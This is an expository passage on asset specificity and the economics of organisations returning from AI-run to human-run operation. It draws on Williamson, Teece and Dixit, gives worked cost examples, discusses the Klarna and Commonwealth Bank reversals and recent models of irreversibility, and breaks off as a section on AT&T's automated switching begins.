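# Asset Specificity and Infrastructure Built Around AI Systems

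## Asset specificity and complementary assets: the basic ideas

In economics, asset specificity is how much an asset's value depends on its current use or user. A delivery truck has low specificity because almost any business can use one, while a factory tooled to make wings for a single aircraft model has high specificity. Oliver Williamson, an American economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, made the idea central to a theory of why firms own some of their suppliers and sign contracts with others.

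The idea applies to artificial intelligence because an organisation that adopts an AI system usually changes other things to suit it. It may rebuild a warehouse, reformat its records, sign a long contract for computing power or reorganise its staff's working day. If people later have to take over the work from the system, only some of that spending will still be useful. Economists developed most of the theory for identifying that part several decades ago, when they were studying who ought to own a factory. Their way of measuring lost value applies well to AI, but their remedies apply only in part because they deal with unreliable partners and do nothing about unusable equipment.

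### Specificity and quasi-rent

Williamson (1985) defined asset specificity by how far other users could put an asset to other uses "without sacrifice of productive value". *The Many Faces of Asset Specificity* (De Vita, Tekaya and Wang, 2011), a review of the research, quotes this definition and lists about two dozen others, most of which mean much the same thing. The most convenient definition for calculations is the share of an asset's value that its owner loses by moving it to the next best use or user. This share ranges from zero for a fully general-purpose asset to 100 percent for one that is worthless anywhere else.

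The quasi-rent measures this loss in money. It is the difference between what an asset earns in its present use and what it would earn in its next best use. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard illustration. A publisher pays the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. Running the press costs the owner $1,500 a day, which leaves $4,000, exactly the daily share of what the owner spent on buying and installing it. A second publisher would pay $3,500 a day, or $2,000 after running costs. The press would bring in $1,000 a day if it were moved to another site.

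The second publisher is therefore the next best user. The quasi-rent is $4,000 minus $2,000, or $2,000 a day, so half of the press's value is specific to the first publisher. Without the second publisher, the next best use is the other site, so the quasi-rent rises to $3,000 and the specific share to three quarters. Klein and colleagues use "quasi-rent" only for the $3,000 and call the $2,000 its appropriable part, but the sums are the same. The press is identical in both cases, but its specificity changes because it depends on who else could use the press.

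A quasi-rent is not the same as a profit, since the owner of the press only breaks even at $5,500. A quasi-rent also doesn't require a monopoly in the usual sense, because any number of press owners could have competed for the job at the start.

### The kinds of specificity

Williamson distinguished four kinds in 1983 and added brand in 1985, and other researchers then added time. De Vita and colleagues go through them:

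- Site specificity. Two facilities stand side by side to save on transport and stock, and moving either would be very expensive. Power stations next to coal mines are the usual case.
- Physical specificity. The equipment's design suits one job, as with the factory for one aircraft's wings.
- Human specificity. Workers learn things on the job that are of little use elsewhere, such as one insurer's rules for settling claims.
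- Dedicated assets. The equipment is ordinary, but only one customer's orders justify having so much of it. A manufacturer that doubles its capacity for a single large buyer has this problem if the buyer leaves.
- Brand. One firm's reputation depends on another's conduct. A hotel that lets an outside company run its restaurant takes the blame for bad meals.
- Time specificity. The asset is worth much less if it arrives late. Shipyards can hold few spare parts, so one late delivery can stop the work.

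In 1995, Zaheer and Venkatraman proposed a seventh kind, procedural specificity, for routines and workflows that suit one partner and are hard to change or reuse. They had service businesses in mind, where there is little custom machinery. Williamson did not include it in his later list. It may be the most useful kind for AI, since an AI system often changes an office's procedures but not its physical setup.

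The list of kinds is best treated as a guide to where to look for value that would disappear, since it gives no way to measure specificity. De Vita and colleagues found no agreed measure, and most of the studies they reviewed looked only at what the supplier had invested. The kinds also overlap, because special equipment tends to need specially trained staff.

### How specific investment leads to hold-up

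Before the press is installed, the publisher can choose among many press owners, and the press owner can choose among many publishers. Afterwards, each has few alternatives. In *Transaction cost economics*, an overview for students, Williamson calls this change from many bidders to few the Fundamental Transformation.

Suppose the first publisher announces that it will pay only $4,000 a day. After running costs the owner keeps $2,500, which is $1,500 less than the daily cost of the press. The owner still accepts, because working for the second publisher would leave only $2,000. The purchase price of the press does not affect the choice because it is a sunk cost, money that no later decision can recover. Economists call the first publisher's tactic hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made an investment that is worth little elsewhere.

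The press owner can also threaten the publisher. A newspaper cannot skip a day, so the owner can claim the press has broken down and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues thought this was perhaps the more realistic threat. They used it to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not.

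Hold-up shifts money from one party to the other. Firms that expect it also pay for standby equipment and larger stocks, and they choose less specialised investments than they otherwise would.

A contract that covered every contingency would remove the problem, but Williamson held that nobody can foresee enough to write one. Most partners get through ordinary surprises in good faith. After a large disturbance, though, one side can gain more by insisting on the letter of the contract than by keeping to its spirit. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), describes two answers. The partners can sign a long contract and back it with commitments that would be costly to break, for instance by each investing in equipment that only the other can use. Or one firm can own both stages of production, so that a common boss settles disputes. Ownership brings bureaucracy and weaker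 incentives, so Williamson expected firms to use the open market for general-purpose assets, long contracts as specificity rises, and common ownership when specificity is highest.

The lecture reports more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006 and describes them as broadly supportive. A footnote adds that specificity is a design choice, since a buyer can ask for a less specialised product and accept somewhat worse performance. This point matters more for AI than it did for Williamson's purpose.

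### The Fisher Body dispute

The most famous example of hold-up involves General Motors and Fisher Body, a Detroit maker of car bodies, though the hold-up may never have happened. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 percent of Fisher and signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its car bodies from the company at cost plus 17.6 percent. In 1926 it bought the other 40 percent. Klein and colleagues argued that it did so to escape hold-up by Fisher. The contract protected Fisher's investment in specialised stamping machines, but it also tied General Motors to Fisher just as demand for closed cars rose sharply. By their account, Fisher charged too much and refused to build its plants next to those of General Motors.

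Ronald Coase, whose work on the boundaries of the firm Williamson built on, found this to be factually wrong. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) found that Fisher had not put its plants far away and that there was no evidence of any hold-up. Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, reports that everyone now accepts the point about the plants, including Benjamin Klein, the lead author of the 1978 paper. Brooks once worked on the case as Coase's research assistant and is hardly neutral, but the weight of Klein's concession does not depend on Brooks's neutrality.

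Benjamin Klein continued to argue that Fisher had held up General Motors. In 2000 he placed the holdup in a 1925 disagreement over a new plant in Flint, Michigan, and in 2007 he identified another in 1922. In the later account, given in *Asset specificity and holdups*, Fisher agreed to build beside General Motors plants only after General Motors provided half the extra capital, and the price formula stayed the same, which made Fisher a large profit. Brooks replies that Fisher had good reason to want compensation, since leaving its big Detroit plants would have weakened its position with other carmakers. Coase regarded the 1925 disagreement as a normal business dispute.

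Coase also had a counterexample. A. O. Smith of Milwaukee made car frames in a highly automated plant hundreds of miles from General Motors, and much of its equipment could be used only for General Motors cars. Yet the two firms stayed separate and on good terms for decades. In 1932, businessmen had told Coase about one simple arrangement that makes this possible, in which the buyer owns the special equipment in the supplier's plant. Klein agrees that General Motors owned the tools and dies that Fisher used to make its car bodies.

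### Objections to the theory

A. O. Smith could be an exception, but some theorists, including Ruzzier (2012) in *Divided we Stand, United we Fall*, have argued that high specificity can itself be a reason for firms to stay separate. An earlier version of the paper, *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration*, explains the mechanism. A supplier whose asset is only slightly specific is always tempted by outside customers and puts effort into appealing to them. When the asset is highly specific, that temptation fades, and so does one of the main drawbacks of dealing through a market.

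Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), in *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies*, instead model people as bargaining wastefully inside firms as well as between them, so a change of ownership changes where the bargaining happens but doesn't end it. In their model, the buyer should own the asset if the buyer's preferred use is likely to be the most profitable one; otherwise an independent supplier should keep it. On their reading, General Motors took over Fisher once its own demand had grown so large that building next to its assembly plants was nearly always the efficient choice. This explanation doesn't require either company to have acted in bad faith. They admit that the model does not explain why the Fisher brothers worked for General Motors under contract while still controlling their own company.

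A broader complaint is about transaction costs, the costs of making, policing and adjusting deals, on which the theory rests. In 1977 the economist Stanley Fischer wrote that they had a "well-deserved bad name", in part because a theorist who can choose the transaction costs can explain almost anything with them. Williamson took the remark seriously and quoted it repeatedly. He replied in his Nobel lecture that only costs that differ between one way of organising and another should count, and that the theory must yield predictions that data could contradict. The 800 tests are a fair answer to Fischer, but the Fisher Body literature is not, because each time the facts went against one hold-up, Klein proposed a different one. Klein's broad definition of a hold-up makes this easier, since it requires only a gap in the contract and a partner who gains from it, with no deceit, and many ordinary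 renegotiations would qualify.

Englander argues in *Technology and Oliver Williamson's economics* that specificity is a fact about technology which Williamson describes in the language of contracts. Where a plant stands and what its machines can make are engineering matters. This is debatable as a criticism of Williamson, but it helps in studying AI infrastructure, because an engineer who knows the relevant prices can often tell whether a particular machine is any use without its original partner. That question is narrower than the disputes above, which are nearly all about whether specificity leads one firm to buy another.

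### Teece's complementary assets

David Teece, an economist at Berkeley, came to specialised assets by studying technology. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, he asks why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. For example, the British company EMI developed the CAT scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973, but left the business within eight years. Part of Teece's answer is that an invention earns nothing by itself. It needs complementary assets, which are the other things people need to get value from the technology, such as a factory, a sales force or a repair network.

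Teece sorts complementary assets by how they and the invention depend on each other. Generic assets need no tailoring to the invention. A running-shoe factory, for example, uses mostly general equipment, and only the moulds for the soles are special. An asset is specialised if the dependence between it and the invention runs one way, and co-specialised if it runs both ways, so that each loses value without the other. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed special repair shops, and those shops depended on the engine.

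Container shipping involves more than one of these relations. Ships and port terminals had to change to take containers, and Teece counts some of those assets as co-specialised. Container shipping also depends heavily on trucking, but trucking depends much less on containers, because a truck that carries containers can be converted to a flatbed at low cost. If containers had failed, terminal owners would therefore have lost far more than truck owners.

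Teece also describes when firms take on such assets. Producers use general-purpose equipment while rival designs are still competing, and buy specialised tooling once one design has won and price begins to matter. An organisation that builds its premises tightly around a technology whose design is still changing commits to specialised assets earlier than the producers Teece describes.

Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, extends the scheme and treats AI as an "enabling technology", one that improves over time and makes further inventions possible in the industries that use it. The paper describes a common kind of complementarity, in which such a technology delivers its full benefit only after somebody redesigns other things. Electricity, for example, needed motors that could be attached to machines, and deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's language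 models, needs large amounts of good data. Teece asks who collects the profit. For a return to human operation, in which people lastingly take over work that an AI or automated system had been doing, the reverse question is what the redesigned things are worth once the technology has gone.

### Specific to a supplier, or specific to AI operation

An asset can be specific to a use or to a user. Peter Klein (not the Klein of the Fisher Body argument) illustrates the difference in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (2007). A machine that can make only one kind of screw has high use specificity. But if many customers want that screw, the machine has low user specificity, and no single customer can hold up its owner. Only user specificity matters for Williamson's question about ownership, and Klein would reserve the term "asset specificity" for it. He later added that "partner" would be a better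 word than "user", because the partner may be a supplier.

Two kinds of asset specificity matter for infrastructure built around AI. An asset is specific to a supplier if it is worth less when another company's AI system replaces the present one. It is specific to AI operation if it is worth less when people do the work instead of any AI or automated system. An asset can have either kind of specificity, both or neither, as these invented examples show.

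| | Not specific to a supplier | Specific to a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| **Not specific to AI operation** | An ordinary office building | Case-handling software that comes only with one company's AI, but has a complete manual mode |
| **Specific to AI operation** | A storage hall with aisles too narrow for people, built to dimensions that several robot makers support | The same hall, with rails that fit only one maker's robots |

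A company that can easily change suppliers may still find it hard to return to people, because the two losses are measured against different alternatives. Suppose the hall in the lower left cell earns $100 an hour with its present robots, $95 with a rival's and $10 with people. Its specificity to the supplier is 5 percent and its specificity to AI operation is 90 percent. A purchasing manager could correctly report that the company is not locked in to its supplier. If a fourth or fifth robot maker entered the market, the hall's specificity to the supplier would fall, but its specificity to AI operation would stay the same.

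Competition among suppliers could even make the second figure worse. Klein and colleagues observed that fear of hold-up discourages firms from specialised investment. A firm that can choose among several vendors has less of this fear, and so less reason to hesitate before building something that only machines can use. This is an inference from the theory, and the size of the effect is unknown.

Both kinds of specificity affect bargaining between the customer and the AI supplier. People who can still do the work are an alternative to the supplier, just as the second publisher was an alternative to the first. If the vendor of the software in the upper right cell raises its price too far, the customer will do the work by hand. The customer in the lower right cell has neither another vendor nor a workforce to turn to, so the supplier's position is strongest there.

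Williamson's two remedies protect the buyer only against the supplier. A long contract can stop a robot maker from raising its prices, and buying the robot maker would stop it more surely, but neither makes the aisle wide enough for people. The owner can address specificity to AI operation by choosing a less specialised design at the start, the possibility in Williamson's footnote, or failing that, by paying a conversion cost later, which is whatever must be spent to make the asset usable by people.

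Data formats, physical plant, contracts and routines raise the problem in different forms. Data formats have no obvious place in Williamson's list, but an organisation may store its records in a form that software reads easily and staff cannot read. Physical plant is the classic case and covers both equipment and site. Contracts are a more unusual kind of asset. A promise to buy computing power for many years binds the buyer even if the buyer no longer needs it, and the capacity the supplier commits to that promise is what Williamson called a dedicated asset. Routines cover human and procedural specificity, including the skills that staff stop practising once a machine does the job. They are the hardest of the four to value, because a company's accounts show what it paid for a robot but rarely the knowledge its employees have lost.

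## How the cost of returning to human operation is calculated

A storage hall that loses 90 percent of its value when people work in it may still be cheap to give up, if an ordinary warehouse is for rent next door. Specificity measures the value that an asset loses. The cost of returning to human operation is the new money that an organisation has to spend, and it consists of four costs less one credit:

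**Cost of returning = conversion cost + hiring and training + contract exit payments + lost output − resale or reuse value**

Premises, equipment, software and records may all cost money to convert. The cost of converting an asset is limited to the cost of replacing it, because a sensible owner would replace the asset if that were cheaper. For the hall, the limit is the cost of moving next door.

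The cost of hiring and training covers recruitment, the wages of new staff while they learn the job, and the time of whoever teaches them. This cost tends to grow over time, as the people who used to do the work leave or forget how.

Contract exit payments are what the organisation owes the AI supplier for stopping early. Suppose a firm must pay for another year of an AI service whether it uses the service or not. It can either leave the fee out of the AI system's running cost, since going back to people will not save it, or include the fee and add the same amount as an exit payment. Both methods give the same answer. An easy mistake is to include the fee but omit the exit payment, which counts the fee as a saving even though the firm still has to pay it.

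Lost output is the value of late orders and unanswered calls while the machines are being phased out and the new staff are still slow. If the firm keeps the machines running alongside the new staff to avoid this loss, the cost of the overlap is counted here instead.

The credit is what the organisation gets for selling its machines, or what it saves by using them elsewhere. It can be negative if old equipment costs more to remove than anyone will pay for it.

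The cost of returning to human operation does not include severance pay. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015), a study of firms entering and leaving markets, lists severance as a typical exit cost because a firm that stops production has to pay off its workers. A firm returning to human operation hires workers instead, and it cannot recover any severance it paid when it adopted the AI system.

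### Why the original investment does not count

A company that has spent $300 million on an automated depot may later think that people could do the work more cheaply. The $300 million is a sunk cost, gone whether the company returns to human workers or keeps the machines, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. A company that counted it as a cost of returning would keep its machines too long.

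The same reasoning applies to a write-off. When the company closes the depot, it may record an impairment charge of nearly $300 million. This charge brings the accounts into line with a loss that has already happened, so it isn't a cost of abandoning automation, though newspapers may report it as one. The company could record the same charge and keep running the machines. Another company, whose machines already had a book value of zero, could return to human operation with no impairment charge and still face an enormous bill for conversion.

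Companies often announce a single restructuring charge that combines impairments with payments to suppliers, landlords and staff. Only the payments can count toward the cost of returning to human operation. A reader who wants to know what a reversal cost has to separate the two, because the total can be several times too high.

Adoption spending does matter in one way. A firm that returns to human operation may later want the AI system back and have to build it a second time. The firm should include that possible future cost when deciding whether to return.

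### Two thresholds instead of one

If switching were free, a firm would use whichever was cheaper, AI or people. Switching costs replace this single threshold with two, one for adopting AI and one for returning to people. The standard analysis is Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), which studies when firms enter and leave a market.

Suppose that adopting AI costs 100, returning to human operation costs 60, and the firm's cost of capital is 10 percent a year. The firm expects today's difference in running costs to last forever. Spending 100 means giving up 10 a year, so the firm adopts AI only if it saves more than 10 a year. Spending 60 means giving up 6 a year, so a firm that already has AI returns to human operation only if AI costs over 6 a year more than people.

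Between these two thresholds the firm keeps whatever it has. If AI costs 3 a year more than people, a firm already using AI will keep it, while one that employs people won't switch, and both choices are right. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause. A firm that adopted AI when it saved 12 a year will still be using it when it costs 5 a year more than people.

Uncertainty pushes the thresholds further apart. A firm losing just over 6 a year gains by returning if the loss lasts. But if AI prices might fall next year, the firm could spend 60 on returning and then regret it. Waiting costs a few more months of losses but avoids that risk. For the same reason, a firm is slower to adopt AI when prices are uncertain.

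Dixit modelled a firm whose selling price follows a random walk, meaning that it is as likely to move one way as the other. The same method works if the annual saving from AI follows a random walk:

| Typical change in the annual saving from year to year | Firm adopts when AI saves more than | Firm returns when AI costs more than people by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
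| 4 | 18.5 | 14.5 |

Let *I* be the cost of adopting, *E* the cost of returning, *ρ* the cost of capital and *σ* the standard deviation of the yearly change. The two thresholds lie at a distance *h* on either side of a midpoint, *ρ*(*I* − *E*)/2, which is 2 in this example. The distance solves the equation *h* − tanh(*ah*)/*a* = *ρ*(*I* + *E*)/2, where *a* = √(2*ρ*)/*σ* and the right-hand side is 8. As *σ* approaches zero, so does the tanh term, so *h* approaches 8 and the thresholds approach 10 and −6.

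Dixit found that hysteresis is significant even when sunk costs are small, and the example shows the same. If both costs fall by 90%, to 10 and 6, the gap between the thresholds without uncertainty also falls by 90%, from 16 to 1.6. With a typical yearly change of 2, the gap falls only from about 25 to 8.

The cost of adopting AI can also delay a return. If returning were free and the typical yearly change were 2, the firm would still wait until AI cost 4.3 a year more than people, because it would be giving up a working system that would cost 100 to rebuild. A firm that can switch its machines off and keep them in working order does not face that cost, and would return sooner.

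Firms do seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses. A company's decision to keep an AI system therefore does not prove that the system is better than people. Keeping a loss-making system is not necessarily a mistake either, although some companies surely are wasting more money on a bad investment. An outsider who sees only that the company has kept the system cannot tell whether doing so is sensible or wasteful.

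### When plant and routines fit each other

The formula adds up its items as if they were independent, but often they are not. A building designed for robots suits the routines of a robotic operation, and neither suits people. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call two activities complements if doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. They show that when a factory's equipment, stock policy and product range are complements, its managers may gain little by modernising only one, and can even lose.

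The point also applies to going back. Here are invented yearly profits for a warehouse:

| | Routines for AI | Routines for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant built for AI** | 100 | 60 |
| **Plant built for people** | 70 | 110 |

The warehouse starts at the upper left with a profit of 100. Changing both the routines and the building to suit human operation would raise profit to 110, but either change alone would lower it. If the managers change only the routines, profit falls to 60 because staff have to work around machines that get in their way. If they change only the building, profit falls to 70.

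This makes small trials misleading. A manager who wants to know whether people could do the work better might put a few of them in the existing building for a month. The trial would come out badly, but it would measure only the upper right cell, not the lower right one. A fair trial needs a separate site where the workers and the building change together.

In the table, if the builders take a year to convert the plant and the old routines continue meanwhile, the warehouse makes 70 instead of 100. The lost output of 30 equals three years of the eventual gain, not including the builders' pay.

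### A customer-service desk

An office has less physical equipment to convert. In a hypothetical example, a company spent $3 million on an AI system that now does the work of 50 customer-service agents, who no longer work there. The company can cancel the AI contract at any time for a fee of $300,000.

The first column of the table gives the cost of replacing the AI system with 50 new agents after a year. The company has to rebuild the screens that agents used and rewrite help articles that only the software can now use. Each new agent costs $8,000 to hire and train. Another department can reuse some of the software. The second column gives the cost if the company changes its mind before any of the original agents have left. The third gives the cost of keeping the AI system and adding ten agents for difficult calls.

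| | Full return after a year | Change of mind before staff leave | Ten agents added beside the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Hiring and training | $400,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Contract exit | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Lost output | $200,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Resale or reuse value | −$150,000 | −$150,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1,000,000** | **$150,000** | **$370,000** |

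A full return costs $1 million. At a 10 percent cost of capital and without uncertainty, returning pays if the AI system costs over $100,000 a year more than people would. If 50 agents earn $60,000 each, $100,000 is about 3 percent of the wage bill, so a modest price rise or a run of expensive errors could justify going back. If the company wrongly added the $3 million it originally spent to the cost of returning, it would wait for a difference of $400,000 a year.

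The cost of returning to human operation depends more on timing than on any single item. In the first month the company can reverse its decision for $150,000, but a year later it needs almost seven times as much. Most of the increase comes from human agents leaving, and the AI system may not have changed at all.

The total in the third column is lower, but the cost per agent is higher, at $37,000 compared with $20,000 in a full return, because ten people need the same screens and help articles as fifty. A company that keeps a small human team from the beginning has already paid for these.

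### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Two companies that changed course in 2025 resemble the cases in the second and third columns. In July, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and offered the 45 people the choice of staying.

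In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person.

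The two companies' costs of returning were quite different, though news reports often paired them as companies that had replaced people with AI and regretted it. The bank acted before it had lost its staff, so it had almost nothing to rebuild. It gave up the wages it had hoped to save, but those are a running cost, not a cost of returning. It had misjudged how much work the bot would take over.

The capacity Klarna lost was easy to buy again, because outside agencies supplied most of its human agents and served many other companies too. In Williamson's terms, Klarna had relied on general-purpose labour. The agencies kept recruiting and training people for their other clients, and Klarna could draw on this workforce without having paid to maintain it.

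Neither case was a lasting return to human operation. Commonwealth Bank kept automated answering, and Klarna's assistant continued to grow. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant did the work of 853 agents, more than before the supposed reversal. The two cases are good evidence that adding or keeping people is cheap while a human operation still exists in the firm or among its suppliers, but they provide little evidence about the cost once that operation is gone.

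### What used equipment sells for

Resale value is a larger part of the calculation outside the office, and economists have actual sale prices to work with there. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, tracked equipment from three aerospace plants in southern California that were closing after the end of the Cold War. They recorded over 20,000 lots, which sold for a total of $18.7 million. For 127 of the more valuable lots, all from one plant, they also knew what the owner had originally paid, so they could compare each sale price with the item's replacement cost, adjusted for inflation and age.

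On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. More specialised equipment sold at larger discounts. Forklifts sold for 42 percent below replacement cost and ordinary machine tools for 63 percent below. Profilers, which cut large sections of wing or fuselage, sold for 84 percent below. By these estimates, a profiler bought new for $100,000 and resold the next day would sell for about $17,000.

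The buyers' identities support the idea that specificity caused much of the loss. Aerospace firms bought 24 percent of the equipment by value, about 30 times their share of American equipment spending, and paid about 40 percent more than outsiders for comparable items. One low-speed wind tunnel still worked perfectly, but its new owner rented it to designers of bicycle helmets and to architects. Most of them had no use for its top speed of 270 miles per hour, the feature that had made it expensive, and would not pay extra for it.

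Some of the loss came from haste rather than specificity. The plant that supplied the 127 lots spent four months finding private buyers, then auctioned what was left. Aerospace firms bought two thirds of the equipment sold privately, measured by value, but only a tenth of what was sold at the public auctions. Another plant, whose owner was heavily in debt, went straight to auction and sold under 5 percent of its equipment to aerospace firms. Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference to impatience, since the plants had similar equipment. An organisation that has to return to human operation quickly can therefore expect to get less for its machines than one that can wait.

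The study may overstate typical losses in some ways and understate them in others. Its prices leave out the auctioneer's fee, usually 10 percent, and the cost of moving machines that weigh several tons, both of which the buyer paid. The industry was shrinking, so the natural buyers were short of money and probably paid a smaller premium than usual. On the other hand, an auction expert rated aerospace 10 out of 10 for how easily other industries can use its equipment, and gave steel a 2. If those ratings are right, steelmakers would lose even more than 72 cents on the dollar.

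Kermani and Ma (2023), in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, extend the measurement to most major American industries. They use estimates, typically prepared by specialist appraisers, of what a firm's assets would fetch if it were broken up and sold. In the average industry, fixed assets such as buildings and machines would bring in 35 percent of their net book value, the original cost less depreciation. A working-paper version, *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms*, attributes about 40 percent of the variation between industries to physical attributes such as how easily the assets can move, how long they last and how standardised they are. This supports the view that specificity depends partly on engineering, though other causes account for most of the variation.

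The resale value of intangible assets such as software and data is harder to estimate. Kermani and Ma's figures suggest that these assets hold their value about as well as fixed assets do. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, argue that this is an artefact of the calculation, because the amount recovered includes money from assets that never appeared on the balance sheet. Suppose a firm has bought software with a book value of $10 million and written more software that its accounts do not value. If the two together sell for $8 million, the recovery rate looks like 80 percent, even if the bought software was worth almost nothing. The objection matters for AI because organisations write much of their own software and prepare much of their own data. It would be unwise to assume a high resale value for these assets in the cost calculation.

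All these studies measure what another firm would pay for an asset, not whether people could use it without AI. The two can differ greatly. An airliner is useless for anything but flying, yet it holds its value because other airlines can buy it. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, the economist Todd Pulvino ran a similar analysis on 391 aircraft that airlines had sold while the industry was growing. He found a discount of about 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

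A warehouse robot could likewise sell well to other robotic warehouses and earn its owner a useful credit, regardless of the condition of the building it leaves. Resale prices therefore help calculate the last item in the formula, but the first item needs an engineer's estimate.

Workers' earnings fell far less than the value of machines. Ramey and Shapiro cite a study of Californian aerospace workers in the same years. Those who left their employer but kept working in the state lost 4 to 5 percent of their earnings on average, although a quarter of them lost 15 percent or more. The study could not follow workers who moved away, so the comparison with the machines' 72 percent loss is rough, but the gap is very large. This makes it harder for a firm to rehire its former workers, because most will have found other jobs at similar pay.

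### Three models in which firms do not return

In several recent mathematical models, people hand work to AI and do not take it back. Three of them, from 2026, do not depend on specific assets, and AI stays for a different reason in each.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that gives each task to whoever does it at the lowest risk-adjusted cost, which is the running cost plus an allowance for errors, legal exposure and damage to reputation. They assume that the AI system's risk-adjusted cost never rises, that the human cost stays fixed, and that switching costs are negligible, so once AI is cheaper for a task, the organisation never returns the task to a human. They call this the irreversibility of automation and note that it holds only under these conditions.

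The mathematics is correct, but the word "irreversibility" overstates the result. The organisation in the model stays with AI only because AI costs less than people and its cost can only fall. If the AI supplier raised its price above the human cost, the organisation would go back to people the same day, with no switching cost. Banerjee and Singh also list switching costs among the things that could cause a return to people, but it is hard to see how, because a cost of going back is a reason to stay with AI.

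Adding specific assets to this model would give it Dixit's two thresholds. The organisation would adopt AI later, because a tiny saving would no longer be enough, and it would keep AI through some price rises. With the earlier figures, AI could cost up to 6 a year more than people before the organisation returned to human operation, and the gap could be larger under uncertainty. The result's name would then fit better, because the result would no longer depend on AI costs falling indefinitely.

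The economist Brian Arthur showed that an inferior technology can win if its value to each user grows with the number of users. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies this to people who accept an AI system's output with little or no checking. Each user's benefit consists of the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, and a gain that grows with the number of people working the same way. As more people stop checking, errors spread and quality falls, but everyone carries on because nobody wants to be the only one still working slowly.

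Hila mentions switching costs in the text, giving the example of someone who stays on a single software platform because moving to several separate services would be too much trouble. But the equation has no term for switching costs. In it, people stay because of what others do, and they could all leave together at no cost.

An invented example shows what specific assets would change. Each of 100 firms gets 5 a year from unchecked AI, plus another 5 because the rest use it too, for a total of 10. A firm that returns to human work alone gets 8 and loses most of the benefit of working like the others, so it stays with AI. If all 100 return together, each gets 8 plus 5, or 13. An agreement or a regulation could solve the problem, and Hila recommends institutional rules. Now suppose that each firm has rebuilt its premises around AI and would have to spend 60 to return, which is 6 a year at a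 10 percent cost of capital. Returning together would then yield 13 minus 6, or 7, which is less than the 10 each firm gets by staying, so an agreement would no longer help.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, derive the result from loss of skill. Their model follows human capability, *H*, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, *D*:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

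The first equation has one part for learning and one for forgetting. Learning is faster when people already have some skill and still do some of the work, while forgetting increases with delegation. A small number, *ε*, represents the ability to learn from almost nothing. In the second equation, delegation rises whenever AI is more capable than people, so less skilled people delegate more and then lose more skill. When skill is near zero, learning is so slow that Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as practically irreversible.

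Park and colleagues have better evidence for the forgetting than for the trap. They fitted the forgetting rate to findings from four fields, including a 21 percent fall in the rate at which experienced endoscopists found growths after 12 weeks of working with AI. But each fit uses one measurement to set one number, so the model could hardly fail to match it. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports the rates of decay but not the model's larger predictions, such as a level of AI capability beyond which human skill collapses.

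Even in the model, recovery is slow rather than impossible. When Park and colleagues reduced *ε*, the ability to start again, from 0.25 to 0.01, recovery time rose from 28 to 78 time units. The 25-fold reduction less than tripled recovery time because learning compounds. The trap holds only while people remain free to delegate. If an organisation insists that people do all the work, *D* is zero, and skill grows slowly at first and then faster. Under the equation, skill then rises from zero to 90 percent in about 6.7/*α* time units when *ε* is 0.01, compared with 3.1/*α* when *ε* is 0.25.

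Unlike a whole society, a single firm can also hire people who learned the work elsewhere. For a firm, then, this kind of irreversibility is largely the cost of hiring and training in the formula. It becomes severe when every employer has automated the same job and nobody outside the firm has the skill.

Specific assets would make the skill problem worse by delaying relearning, an effect that simply adding the two costs misses. In the model, people relearn only by doing some of the work, and they cannot do it in a building with no room for them. They have to wait until the building is converted, so the conversion time is added to the learning time.

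## AT&T's change from operators to automatic switching

Most documented returns to human work follow a failed project. The American telephone network is a useful comparison because its automation, which used electromechanical switching rather than AI, worked and lasted. In the 1920s AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephones, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators, nearly all of them women. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) is the fullest account of the change and examines why AT&T took so long to replace them.

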